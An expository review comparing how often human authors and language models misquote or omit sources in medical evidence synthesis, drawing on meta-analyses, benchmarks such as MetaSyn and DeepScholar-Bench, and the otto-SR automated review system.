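Researchers have been counting misquotations in medical journals since 1985. Their counts are an obvious human baseline for judging a model's citations, but only if the counts for humans and the model cover the same kind of error.

### Bibliographic and quotation errors

A bibliographic error is a mistake in the reference itself, such as a misspelt author's name or a wrong page number. A quotation error is a claim that the cited source doesn't support, whether or not the author quotes the source directly. It can occur even when the reference has no bibliographic errors.

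Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, gives examples of major and minor quotation errors. In a major error, the source contradicts the claim, doesn't support it or is unrelated to it. For example, one paper cited an article for the claim that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article was about treatment and didn't discuss causes. A minor error leaves the meaning roughly intact. For example, another paper reported no link between vitamin A in the blood and cancer, but its source had looked only at breast cancer.

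Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a result that came from an original study.

### The 17% estimate

The broadest evidence comes from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), which pooled 46 studies in which people checked 32,074 quotations in medical texts from 1984 to 2022. It found that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong.

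| Type of error | Studies | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1% to 20.0% | 5% to 46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4% to 10.0% | 2% to 26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.5% | 1% to 38% |
| Secondary quotations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3% to 8.5% | 1% to 36% |

The last three rows don't add up to the first because not every study reported each type. The prediction interval is the range in which a similar study's rate would probably fall. It is so wide that 17% is best treated as an average over very different journals and checkers.

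Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in quotation accuracy over time, though their interval estimate is consistent with the odds of an error falling by about a quarter or rising by about a fifth per decade. In a 2020 study by Baethge, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message and only 5% were negligible.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review by the same two researchers, put the error rate at 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% comes from a change in counting. The earlier review mostly divided errors by the number of references checked, but authors often cite the same reference more than once. Suppose checkers find 25 errors among 100 references that are cited 156 times in total. The error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. In the newer analysis, 22 studies reported only the number of references, so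 Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations using the average of 1.56 per reference. When they applied this method to the 28 studies from the 2015 review, the error rate was 17.0%.

This correction may overestimate the number of quotations, and so underestimate the error rate, if the checkers in those 22 studies looked at only one quotation per reference. The 24 studies that needed no estimate had an average error rate of 21.5%. Mogull, who also estimated missing totals but left out secondary quotations, found 14.5%. A range of roughly 15% to 25% is therefore more defensible than any single figure.

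Outside medicine, *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked 250 random citations from high-impact journals and found that 25% were wrong (95% confidence interval about 20% to 31%).

### Quotation errors in systematic reviews

Most of this evidence comes from original research articles. Baethge and Jergas note that the studies they pooled rarely examined reviews. One exception covered 99 references in pharmacology review articles, but it was published in 1989, before Cochrane existed.

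*Case study in major quotation errors* (Stang, Jonas and Poole, 2018) examined how papers cite a commentary that criticised the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a tool for judging the quality of observational studies. Of 100 randomly sampled papers that cited the commentary, 96 were systematic reviews, and 94 of those presented it as supporting the scale. Because the study covers a single source, it can't provide an error rate for systematic reviews in general. Baethge and Jergas excluded single-source studies, since researchers may choose a source because others keep misquoting it.

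The case suggests that errors in reviews may go unnoticed outside the outcome data. Cochrane requires two people to extract that data independently, but the rule doesn't cover a sentence in the methods section that cites a commentary.

*Quotation Accuracy of Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Protocols on Acupuncture* (Morán, Romero-Moreno and colleagues, 2021) reports that 31.4% of the citations to review protocols that it checked were wrong, nearly always because the citing paper treated a plan as a finished review. One paper attributed treatment results to a protocol, which had none. The percentage is unreliable because the study gives its total as 121 citations, but its counts of wrong (38), correct (109) and unverifiable (18) citations add up to 165.

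Nobody seems to have measured how often systematic reviews misquote their sources in a random sample of citations. That rate would be the most important baseline here, so the 17% figure is used as a substitute.

### An automated check that flagged 34%

Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, report a much higher rate. Their method marked 981 of 2,898 citations (34%) as erroneous. For each citation, software extracted the citing sentence and selected five relevant sentences from the cited article. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now several generations old, then judged whether the citation was accurate.

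The citations came from 2,000 articles but all pointed to the 100 most-cited articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection, so they are not a random sample of biomedical citations. Authors may cite very famous papers out of habit, without rereading them.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Sarol and colleagues tested the method on citations that people had already labelled. It was right 69% of the time and caught 113 (51%) of the 220 known errors. When they gave Gemini the whole article instead, it caught only 55.

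Anyone who knows a grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can estimate the true error rate from the share it flags:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With 34% of citations flagged and a sensitivity of 51%, a false-alarm rate of 20% implies that about 44% of the citations were wrong, while a rate of 30% implies about 18%. The conference abstract doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so the 34% figure is weak evidence for any particular error rate.

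*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier project that produced the labelled citations. Life-science students graded 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited articles and marked 39.2% as wrong (18.0% as major errors and 21.2% as minor). The students found even more errors than Gemini flagged in a similar sample, which suggests that Gemini isn't the main reason for the high rate.

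Part of the high error rate is due to how errors were defined. The largest category, at 13.6% of all citations, was a new one called "etiquette", for citations that left it unclear what the author was taking from the source. Without this category, the rate falls to 25.6%. Agreement between the students was also modest, with a kappa of 0.31 even after a round of practice, compared with an average of 0.73 across the seven studies in the 2025 meta-analysis that reported agreement.

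The corpus paper itself misquotes the 2015 meta-analysis. It reports that 25.4% of medical *articles* contained a quotation error, but the figure was the percentage of *references* with an error. If each reference had a 25.4% chance of containing an error, almost every article with 50 references would contain at least one.

### Whether automatic graders are stricter than people

If LLM judges reject more citations than people do, even in human writing, some of the apparent gap between models and human authors comes from the judges.

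Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, gave GPT models 250 pairs of statements and references from journal articles, along with the cited papers. GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 56% of the pairs that people had judged fully supported, and GPT-4o accepted 59%. GPT-4 Turbo marked down one statement for giving copper as an example of a transition metal catalyst, because the cited article didn't name copper. Researchers often paraphrase or generalise in this way, and human checkers usually accept it.

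This could have a large effect on a comparison. If people would accept 83 of 100 citations, a judge that accepts 59% of those 83 would wrongly mark down the other 34. Accepting "partially substantiated" citations would remove many of these errors, because the models had often given that rating.

Other judges have been too lenient. In the 2024 corpus test, GPT-4 accepted 90% of the accurate citations but recognised very few of the inaccurate ones that were on topic. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a test of generated literature surveys, the automatic judge disagreed with human auditors on 4 of 24 citations and was more lenient each time. *CiteLLM* (2026), a paper on a reference-finding tool, reports that GPT-5 also rated citations more favourably than people did. The last two tests used machine-selected citations, so they don't show how the same judges would rate citations in human writing.

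Automatic graders therefore don't err in one consistent direction, and no standard correction would make their scores comparable with human ones. Their errors depend on the model, the prompt and the amount of source text. In the 2024 corpus, software that retrieved 20 sentences from each article still missed nearly half of the sentences that people had marked as evidence.

Citation checks flag some references for reasons unrelated to the author. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), software failed to match 939 of 5,514 citations to a real source. Of those 939, 78.5% failed because of problems reading the reference, and only 5.1% appeared not to exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), at least 24% of the citations that a judge couldn't verify pointed to paywalled or blocked pages.

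### Comparing people with models

Human authors get about 17 of every 100 cited statements wrong. Models get anywhere from a few to more than half wrong, depending on the test. The human and model error rates can't be compared directly because of several differences between them.

Studies of how accurately human authors quote their sources examine only statements that have a citation, and Baethge and Jergas found none that counted missing citations. By contrast, some tests of language models also count uncited claims as failures.

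Standards also differ in strictness. In one of their own studies, Jergas and Baethge accepted examples of a debate as references for the statement that psychiatrists had long debated the question. A strict judge would look for a source that described the debate as long-standing. On the other hand, many human studies count a secondary quotation as an error, while a checker that tests only whether the page supports the claim will pass it. This leniency could matter in a review, where citing another review instead of the trial can hide double counting.

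The failure rate in *OpenBioRQ* also depends on how strictly citations are judged. Of every 100 model citations, 16 had no support, and the number of failures rises to 63 if partly supported citations are included. The closest figures for human authors are 8 major errors and 17 errors of any kind per 100 citations. The models look worse on both measures, but a "partly supported" citation isn't necessarily a minor error by the standards of the human studies.

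Studies of human authors and tests of models also differ in their graders, subjects and sources. In most of the human studies, people checked medical journal articles. Many model tests use LLM judges on general questions, with sources that range from short web pages to long reports. Supporting evidence is harder to find in a long paper, especially if it is in a table, so the same citation may pass or fail depending on how much the grader reads.

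*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares AI-written "related work" sections for 63 computer science papers with the published sections.

| Writer | Citations that support at least one claim in the sentence | Sentences with full support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human authors, checked by hand | 90% | 85% |
| Search agent with Claude Opus 4 | 70% | 76% |
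| OpenAI's deep research agent (o3) | 40% | 14% |
| The researchers' own system, with GPT-4.1 and Claude | 94% | 90% |

Human authors did better than the off-the-shelf agents and about as well as a system that filters and ranks its sources before writing. However, the humans and the AI systems were graded differently. GPT-4o scored the AI systems using the snippets they had worked from, while Patel and colleagues checked a small sample of the human citations by hand. They did this because the automatic judge had only the titles and abstracts of the human authors' sources, and so scored the human writing too low. The AI systems also used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

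Ordinary research agents have probably misquoted sources more often than human authors, but better-designed systems may already be close to the human rate. The available tests can't show how large the gap is.

### The right baseline for each score

A screening or extraction score can't be compared with a quotation error rate. A model that screens with 95% sensitivity misses 5% of the *eligible studies*, while a 17% misquotation rate means that authors misrepresent a source in 17% of their *cited statements*. Concluding that the model is three times as accurate would be meaningless, because screening involves no written claim and a misquotation doesn't remove a study from the review.

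Extracting data is a different task from citing a source, though both involve reading a paper and reporting what it found. An extractor fills in a form with defined fields, often with a second person checking, while an author chooses what to claim and which source to cite. The same researcher could copy every number correctly and then exaggerate the result in the discussion section.

Each model score needs a human score for the same task.

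| Model score | Human baseline |
| --- | --- |
| Screening sensitivity | One person 86.6%, two people 97.5% |
| Extraction errors | Sensitivity 86.5% and major errors 2.7% for people alone in six reviews |
| Agreement on risk of bias | Kappa among trained reviewers, from below 0 to 0.56 |
| References with wrong details | Median of 38% in older studies |
| References to sources that don't exist | About 1 in 24,000 in published biomedical papers |
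| Cited statements without support | 16.9%, including 8.0% with major errors |

The 38% comes from a 2008 Cochrane review, as summarised in *Citation accuracy*, an online overview of the evidence. It is best compared with results such as those in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, where 51% of 2,736 references had at least one wrong detail. Even this comparison is rough, because the most common mistake in ChatGPT-5's references was in the PubMed identification number, which many printed reference lists leave out.

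ChatGPT-5 also invented 7.1% of those references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit that found 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references in published papers, or about 0.004%. That rate is far lower, but authors and editors could remove fake references before publication, while nobody had filtered ChatGPT's answers.

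The human baseline also increasingly includes errors made with AI. The rate of fake references in that audit rose twelvefold from 2023 to 2025. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 respondents said they cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. To account for this, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses the rate of unmatched references from before language models as its baseline and treats the later excess as a sign of AI use. The 17% quotation error rate is largely unaffected, because the quotations behind it date from 2022 or earlier.

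### An experiment that would settle the comparison

A fair test would have the same people grade human and model answers to the same questions, without knowing who wrote them. Researchers could commission experienced review authors to write short evidence summaries without AI, and have several current models write summaries of the same length. Using published reviews instead of commissioning new summaries would be cheaper, but recent reviews may contain AI-written text, and older ones may be in the models' training data.

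Everyone would use the same search date and have access to the same full texts. The researchers would put all the summaries into one format, then draw a random sample of cited statements from each. Two graders would independently compare each sampled statement with the full source, including its tables, and classify it as having no error, a minor error, a major error or only a secondary source. A third grader would settle disagreements. The graders should also mark claims that lack a needed citation.

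Blinding may fail if the graders recognise the models' style, so at the end they should guess who wrote each text. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, their judgements may be biased.

The sample would need about 775 statements per group to detect a difference between error rates of 17% and 12% with 80% power, if each statement were independent. But errors tend to cluster within a text. With 20 statements per text and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the requirement roughly doubles, to about 1,500 statements from 75 texts per group. The 2024 corpus was about that size.

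Running an LLM judge on the same statements would show whether it treats human and model writing equally. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) ran this kind of test on a judge that classified whether a citation supports or disputes earlier work. The judge agreed with people about as well on model-written sentences (kappa 0.51) as on human-written ones (0.60). If a judge of citation support passed the same test, researchers could use it to compare new models with people without repeating all the human grading.

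## Studies and findings left out of the synthesis

A summary can cite its sources correctly and still mislead through its choice of sources. Suppose five trials tested the same treatment, each estimating its effect with a standard error of 0.10, where a positive effect favours the treatment.

| Trial | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 |
| D | −0.15 |
| E | −0.20 |

A fixed-effect meta-analysis of all five trials, which assumes that they estimate one true effect, gives a pooled effect of 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.17), which doesn't establish a benefit. The pooled effect would be a clear benefit of 0.25 (0.14 to 0.36) if a summary cited only trials A, B and C, and a clear harm of −0.175 (−0.31 to −0.04) if it cited only D and E.

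Leaving out D and E also hides the disagreement between the trials. I², the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain, is about 82% for all five trials but 0% for A, B and C alone. A reader who saw only those three would have no reason to suspect a problem. With all five, reviewers should look for a reason for the disagreement, such as different doses or sicker patients, before they rely on any average. A random-effects model, which lets the true effect differ between trials, widens the five-trial interval to −0.13 to 0.29.

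In selective synthesis, a summary's conclusion depends on which of the available findings its author used or stressed. A search that misses studies has the same effect, but in selective synthesis the model has the studies and doesn't use them.

### How researchers measure omission

Citation checks cover only what is in the text, so a summary of trials A, B and C can score 100% for both citation precision and citation recall even if it omits a relevant fourth trial. Hirsch and colleagues, for example, traced errors back from sentences in the final report, so they could not detect trials missing from it.

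To detect omissions, a researcher needs a list of what the text should have contained:

study coverage = eligible studies that the synthesis uses / eligible studies available to it

fact coverage = reference facts that the text conveys / all reference facts

The summary of A, B and C has a study coverage of 60%. Study coverage, like sensitivity, counts a tiny pilot the same as a large trial. Fact coverage depends on who wrote the reference facts. Researchers can also compare the summary's conclusion with that of a full review, but a model can reach the right conclusion by luck.

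Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured fact coverage against Cochrane reviews. They turned each review's objectives into a question, split its published conclusions into single facts, and used GPT-5.4 mini to check whether a model's answer conveyed each fact. The search tools blocked Cochrane pages and anything published after the review, so that the models couldn't copy the conclusion.

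In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models on 185 reviews. The models covered between 37% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 48% (Claude Opus 5.5) of the reference facts, and GPT-6.1 Sol covered 45%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest coverage but the lowest factual precision (26%), a score that falls when an answer contains facts that the review contradicts or doesn't support. In the earlier tests, longer answers generally covered more facts but were less precise.

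This shortfall is only partly due to models leaving out evidence they had retrieved. Some searches missed evidence, and the judge counted a fact as missing if the answer stated it too broadly or with the wrong degree of certainty. The two doctors who labelled facts for the study agreed on only 83% of them. But when Jung and colleagues read 20 logs from model runs, they found synthesis errors in 18 and retrieval or source-selection errors in only 6. They also tested OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, without blocking the Cochrane reviews, and it still covered only 52% of the facts.

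### Eligible studies that never reach the report

Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, evaluated the search separately from the steps that follow it. They matched the studies included in 86 published meta-analyses to articles in a collection of 140,585 PubMed records. Then they counted how many of those eligible articles each system retrieved and how many its final report listed.

All three systems used GPT-5.4. The simplest received up to 200 titles and abstracts with the review's eligibility criteria and wrote a report in one pass. GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, searched in several rounds. ProtoMA, the researchers' own system, recorded whether to include or exclude each article before it wrote anything.

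| System | Eligible articles it had | Eligible articles in its report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pass, normal ranking | 91.7% | 48.4% |
| One pass, eligible articles first | 100% | 48.6% |
| One pass, eligible articles only | 100% | 48.0% |
| GPT-Researcher, normal ranking | 72.3% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, eligible articles first | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| ProtoMA | 79.3% | 39.3% |

In the third row, GPT-5.4 had every eligible article and nothing else, but its reports listed fewer than half of those articles. Eight of the 86 reports listed no included articles. Without those eight, coverage would still be only about 53%.

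Screening decisions may explain the omissions. ProtoMA's records show that it accepted only 49% of the eligible articles it retrieved and that every article it accepted appeared in the final report. Its losses after retrieval therefore came from screening, not from a lack of space in the report. In the one-pass runs, GPT-5.4 may also have screened out eligible articles. Xie and colleagues used the same prompt throughout, so it did not state that all the articles were eligible, and an abstract often lacks the detail needed to confirm a criterion. That would be consistent with how strict newer models are in screening tests.

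DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 did little better than GPT-5.4, listing 51% of the eligible articles under the normal ranking. Listing more studies didn't reliably improve the conclusion. With a better search method, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's coverage rose from 45% to 51%, but the share of reports whose conclusion matched the published one in direction (positive, negative or mixed) fell from 59% to 51%. With 86 reviews, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance.

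#### Limits on length

The one-pass reports had no cap on the number of articles, but with the best search method they listed only 10 to 13 on average. The short lists explain only part of the loss, because a list of 12 eligible articles would have covered 74% of the eligible articles in these reviews.

A strict cap on citations makes a model's selection of papers more lopsided. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 papers at a time and asked for a short review or opinion piece. In pilot runs without a cap, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the pattern from random choice. When citations were capped at 10, the models clearly favoured some papers over others. Someone who asks for a one-page summary of 30 trials is imposing a similar cap, probably without realising it.

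#### The length and order of the input

A model given more articles may not use the additional evidence. For 12 of the 86 reviews, Xie and colleagues increased the number of articles supplied from 5 to 200. The share of eligible articles supplied to GPT-5.4 rose from 33% to 91%, but the share that appeared in its reports rose only from 17.5% to 36.5%.

The order of the articles seemed to matter little. Putting every eligible article at the front of the list, including the 8% that the search had missed, changed coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. This test is indirect because the normal ranking already put about half of the eligible articles in the first 20. A better test would shuffle the same trials several times and check whether the conclusion changes, but nobody seems to have published one for evidence reviews.

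#### Reading only part of each paper

A model that reads only abstracts can't use results that appear only in the full paper. Chaganti tested whether a small model would use more of its sources if it saw more of each one. When the model had exactly the right papers, it cited 62.5% of them after reading 400 characters of each and 60.4% after reading 1,500. The extra text did make its claims more accurate. But 1,500 characters is about the length of an abstract, so the test doesn't show how full papers would affect the model's use of sources.

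Jung and colleagues' results hint that research agents may find more of the relevant facts when they open full pages. DR Tulu, a small research agent, worked almost entirely from short extracts, opening a full page in 0.4% of its tool calls, and covered 17% of the reference facts. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of similar size, opened pages in 29% of its calls and covered 25%. The two models differ in other ways, so the full pages may not be the reason.

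### Preference for certain papers

If a model omitted studies at random, the pooled effect would be less precise but still correct on average. Systematically omitting certain kinds of studies is more dangerous because it can bias the pooled effect.

Alemohammad and colleagues designed their test to measure such preferences. They used 120 real machine-learning papers and drew each set of 30 at random. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the author names, reassigned the years, and gave the models no citation counts or journal names. Each of 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 120 texts, each with at most 10 citations.

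The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% for random choice. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper had appeared in about 30 sets and random choice would have left out almost none. The models largely favoured the same papers, even across companies, so even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

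Eight human experts who chose from some of the same sets showed no such preference for highly cited papers. The most-cited tenth of papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice on those sets. However, one expert did most of the work, and citing papers in an essay differs from applying eligibility criteria. The experiment also can't show whether the neglected papers had less favourable results.

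Models also favour highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references given by ten models. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), large experiments by Algaba and colleagues found that models also favour recent papers, short titles and prestigious journals when they generate reference lists.

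These findings apply most directly to lists that a model generates itself. A model working from a fixed set of trials has less opportunity to favour famous ones, but what it learned in training may still affect its answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered questions about systematic reviews more accurately when the review was highly cited.

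The preference for recent papers may not extend to agents that search. In some of the logs Jung and colleagues read, agents opened older studies and skipped newer, better ones.

### Conflicting evidence

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models without a search step. They wrote 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave the models the studies behind each answer. The possible answers were that an outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, that the effect was uncertain, or that the data were insufficient.

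DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62% of its answers correct, and GPT-4.1 scored 60%. Both models are now old. All the models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and they often chose a more definite answer. Accuracy also fell as the input got longer. The models still struggled with weak or conflicting evidence when a prompt told them to consider study design and grade the evidence.

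DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer and 41% of the time when none did. The method partly produces this gap, because the researchers decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. If it could find the right answer in each study separately, it would naturally find it in all of them together. Studies can also disagree with the review without conflicting with each other, since several small trials can each be inconclusive and still show a clear effect when pooled.

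In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) directly measured how models handle contradictory sources. They compared each claim with every supplied document separately and counted the claims that one document supported and another contradicted. Many support checks instead treat the sources as one body of text and pass a claim if any document supports it. Liu and colleagues also treated partial support as support, so that a sentence that fairly described both sides would not count against the model.

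In one study, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B were given 100 questions along with conflicting web pages. Between 50% and 56% of the models' claims conflicted with at least one page. Prompting the models for balance made little difference, lowering the rate for GPT-5.4 Mini from 51.3% to 50.2% at best. The questions covered matters of opinion such as web design, so the rate for clinical trials could be quite different.

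A model might also favour studies that agree with the way the user frames the question. A researcher could test this by supplying the same trials twice, asking once whether a drug relieves pain and once why it relieves pain so well, and comparing which trials the model used each time. No one seems to have run this experiment on a fixed set of trials.

#### Counting a trial twice

Double counting distorts a synthesis much as omission does, because it gives some trials too much weight. If reviewers counted trial A twice, the pooled effect of the five trials would rise from 0.08 to 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20), and an inconclusive result would appear to show a benefit.

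Double counting can easily happen when a trial has several publications. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much credit to several papers from the same trial, and its title suggests that recognising the link doesn't solve the problem. Earlier reviews of the same question can also cause double counting. Of the 1,135 ineligible articles that Xie and colleagues' best search method ranked in its top 20, about 15% were reviews or meta-analyses.

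#### Retracted studies

Retracted studies should be left out of a synthesis, but a model may fail to identify them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. The models incorrectly classified the article as not retracted in 82% (GPT OSS 120B), 84% (Gemma 3 27B) and 88% (DeepSeek R1 72B) of cases. When they did identify a retraction, their stated reason was often wrong.

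Thelwall tested language models on the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted and found only 28 false claims of retraction. A review team still shouldn't ask a model to recall retractions, since software can look up each article in a current database.

### Findings and caveats lost from a single study

A model can include a study and still leave out part of what it found. Jung and colleagues describe an answer reporting that childhood obesity programmes lowered body mass index, increased physical activity and improved diets. The answer left out the Cochrane review's conclusion that the programmes may slightly improve quality of life. Checking the claims in the answer would not reveal the missing outcome.

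Limits on a finding are also easy to lose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- described a whole category of people or things instead of the participants studied
- used the present tense
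- recommended an action

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of their summaries by six models in March 2025, contained such a conclusion. One prompt asked only for a summary, and the other also told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
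| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Among the models given both prompts, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. A vague request for accuracy may therefore fail to help, or even do harm. More specific instructions, such as those Singha Roy and colleagues combined with full documents, seem to work better.

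The counts overstate how often a summary would mislead. One of the "overgeneralisations" changed "bariatric surgery … was associated" with less cancer to "is associated", which would hardly affect a reader's decision. Other overgeneralisations matter more. One abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

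A model can also lose a study's limitations earlier, during data extraction, as in SciLitBench.

### Omission by human authors

Human authors also select and overstate findings. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Scientific citations favor positive results*, pooled studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without, and articles whose authors said the results supported their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as those whose authors didn't. A model that disproportionately selects highly cited papers will probably inherit some of this bias, even if it doesn't select for positive results directly.

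Spin is writing that makes a result look better than it is. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) examined 72 trials whose main result was not statistically significant and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts (*Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*). A model that summarises such an abstract faithfully will repeat the spin, which is another reason to work from the results tables in the full paper.

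Trialists also leave whole outcomes out of their reports. Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, compared 102 trials with their protocols. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, introduced or omitted at least one primary outcome. The problem also affects careful reviews. Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials on a cohort of systematic reviews*, looked at 283 Cochrane reviews. In 34% of the reviews, they strongly suspected that the investigators of at least one trial had withheld results for the review's main outcome.

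These rates measure different things from the model tests, so they can't show whether models omit more than people do. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people directly, using summaries of 100 medical articles. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the people were experts writing for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Other human writers, such as press officers, might do worse than the experts.

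### Accounting for every study

A review team can prevent many of these omissions by finalizing the list of studies before a model writes anything. People complete the screening, group reports of the same trial, and give each trial an identifier. They take the list of outcomes from the protocol.

The model then fills in a row for every trial and outcome. Each row contains the result and its supporting passage, or records that the trial didn't measure the outcome or measured it but didn't report a usable number. Software compares the identifiers with the fixed list and rejects the table if any are missing, so a table containing only A, B and C would fail if the list had five trials. If the table passes, the software calculates the pooled effect from all the usable results.

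The written summary can be short because the table and the forest plot (a chart of every trial's result) show all the studies. But the model could complete the table perfectly and then discuss only some of the trials in the summary. A person or a second program should therefore check that the summary gives the pooled result, the number of trials behind it and any trials that found an effect in the opposite direction.

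ProtoMA recorded its decision on each article, so Xie and colleagues could find out where it lost studies. Its reports still covered fewer eligible articles than the one-pass reports did. Such records only help if someone acts on them, and ProtoMA screened an average of 72 articles per review, few enough that a person could realistically have checked every rejection.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a complete table leads to better conclusions. Researchers could repeat the MetaSyn run in which GPT-5.4 received only eligible articles, but tell it that all of them are eligible and require a table row for each. The software would force study coverage to 100%, so the researchers would instead need to measure whether the reports matched the published reviews' conclusions and key findings more often.

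## Whole reviews produced with language models

In a whole review, losses compound from one step to the next. Suppose a search finds 95% of the eligible studies, abstract screening keeps 96% of them and full-text screening keeps 96%. If the three steps make independent errors, the share that survives is

0.95 × 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.876

The review loses about 12 of every 100 eligible studies, although no single step loses more than 5%.

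### When errors overlap

The multiplication is exact if each percentage describes only the studies that remain after the previous step. Published scores usually come from separate tests on fixed sets of records, so the true result depends on how much the losses at each step overlap. With no overlap, 87% of studies remain. If screening would have lost only studies that the search had already missed, 95% remain. Assuming independent losses therefore gives a result close to the worst case. Some overlap is likely, because a trial with a vague abstract is hard both to find and to screen.

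One check is a weaker backup for another when both make the same errors. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' orthopaedic test, about 16% of the fields for participants and surgical details had no fully correct answer from either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, though most of these answers lacked only a minor detail. People and models can also struggle with the same items. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports that human reviewers had disagreed with each other in 61% of the cases where ISLaR 2.0 made an extraction error and 21% of those where it made an abstract screening error.

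*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of screening in software engineering, recommends running a model several times and automating only the unanimous decisions. It also recommends checking a sample of those decisions, since a badly worded prompt can produce the same mistake in every run.

Besides losing studies, models make errors when extracting data. A trial with a yes-or-no outcome contributes four numbers to a meta-analysis. If a model gets each number right 93% of the time and its errors are independent, all four will be right in 75% of trials. Combined with the 88% above, this means about 65 of every 100 eligible trials would enter the analysis with correct data. If the errors always occurred together, as when a model reads the wrong table, about 81 would.

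### otto-SR

The most discussed attempt to automate most of a review is otto-SR, by Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues. The latest version of their preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes tests in four phases.

| Phase | Material | otto-SR | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
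| Data extraction | 4,495 items from 495 studies in 7 reviews | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% |
| Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | AC2 of 0.98 (RoB 2), 0.95 (Newcastle–Ottawa scale) and 0.74 (QUADAS-2, for diagnostic studies) | No comparison |
| Updating reviews | 12 Cochrane reviews, 146,276 records | 114 eligible studies | 64 in the original reviews |

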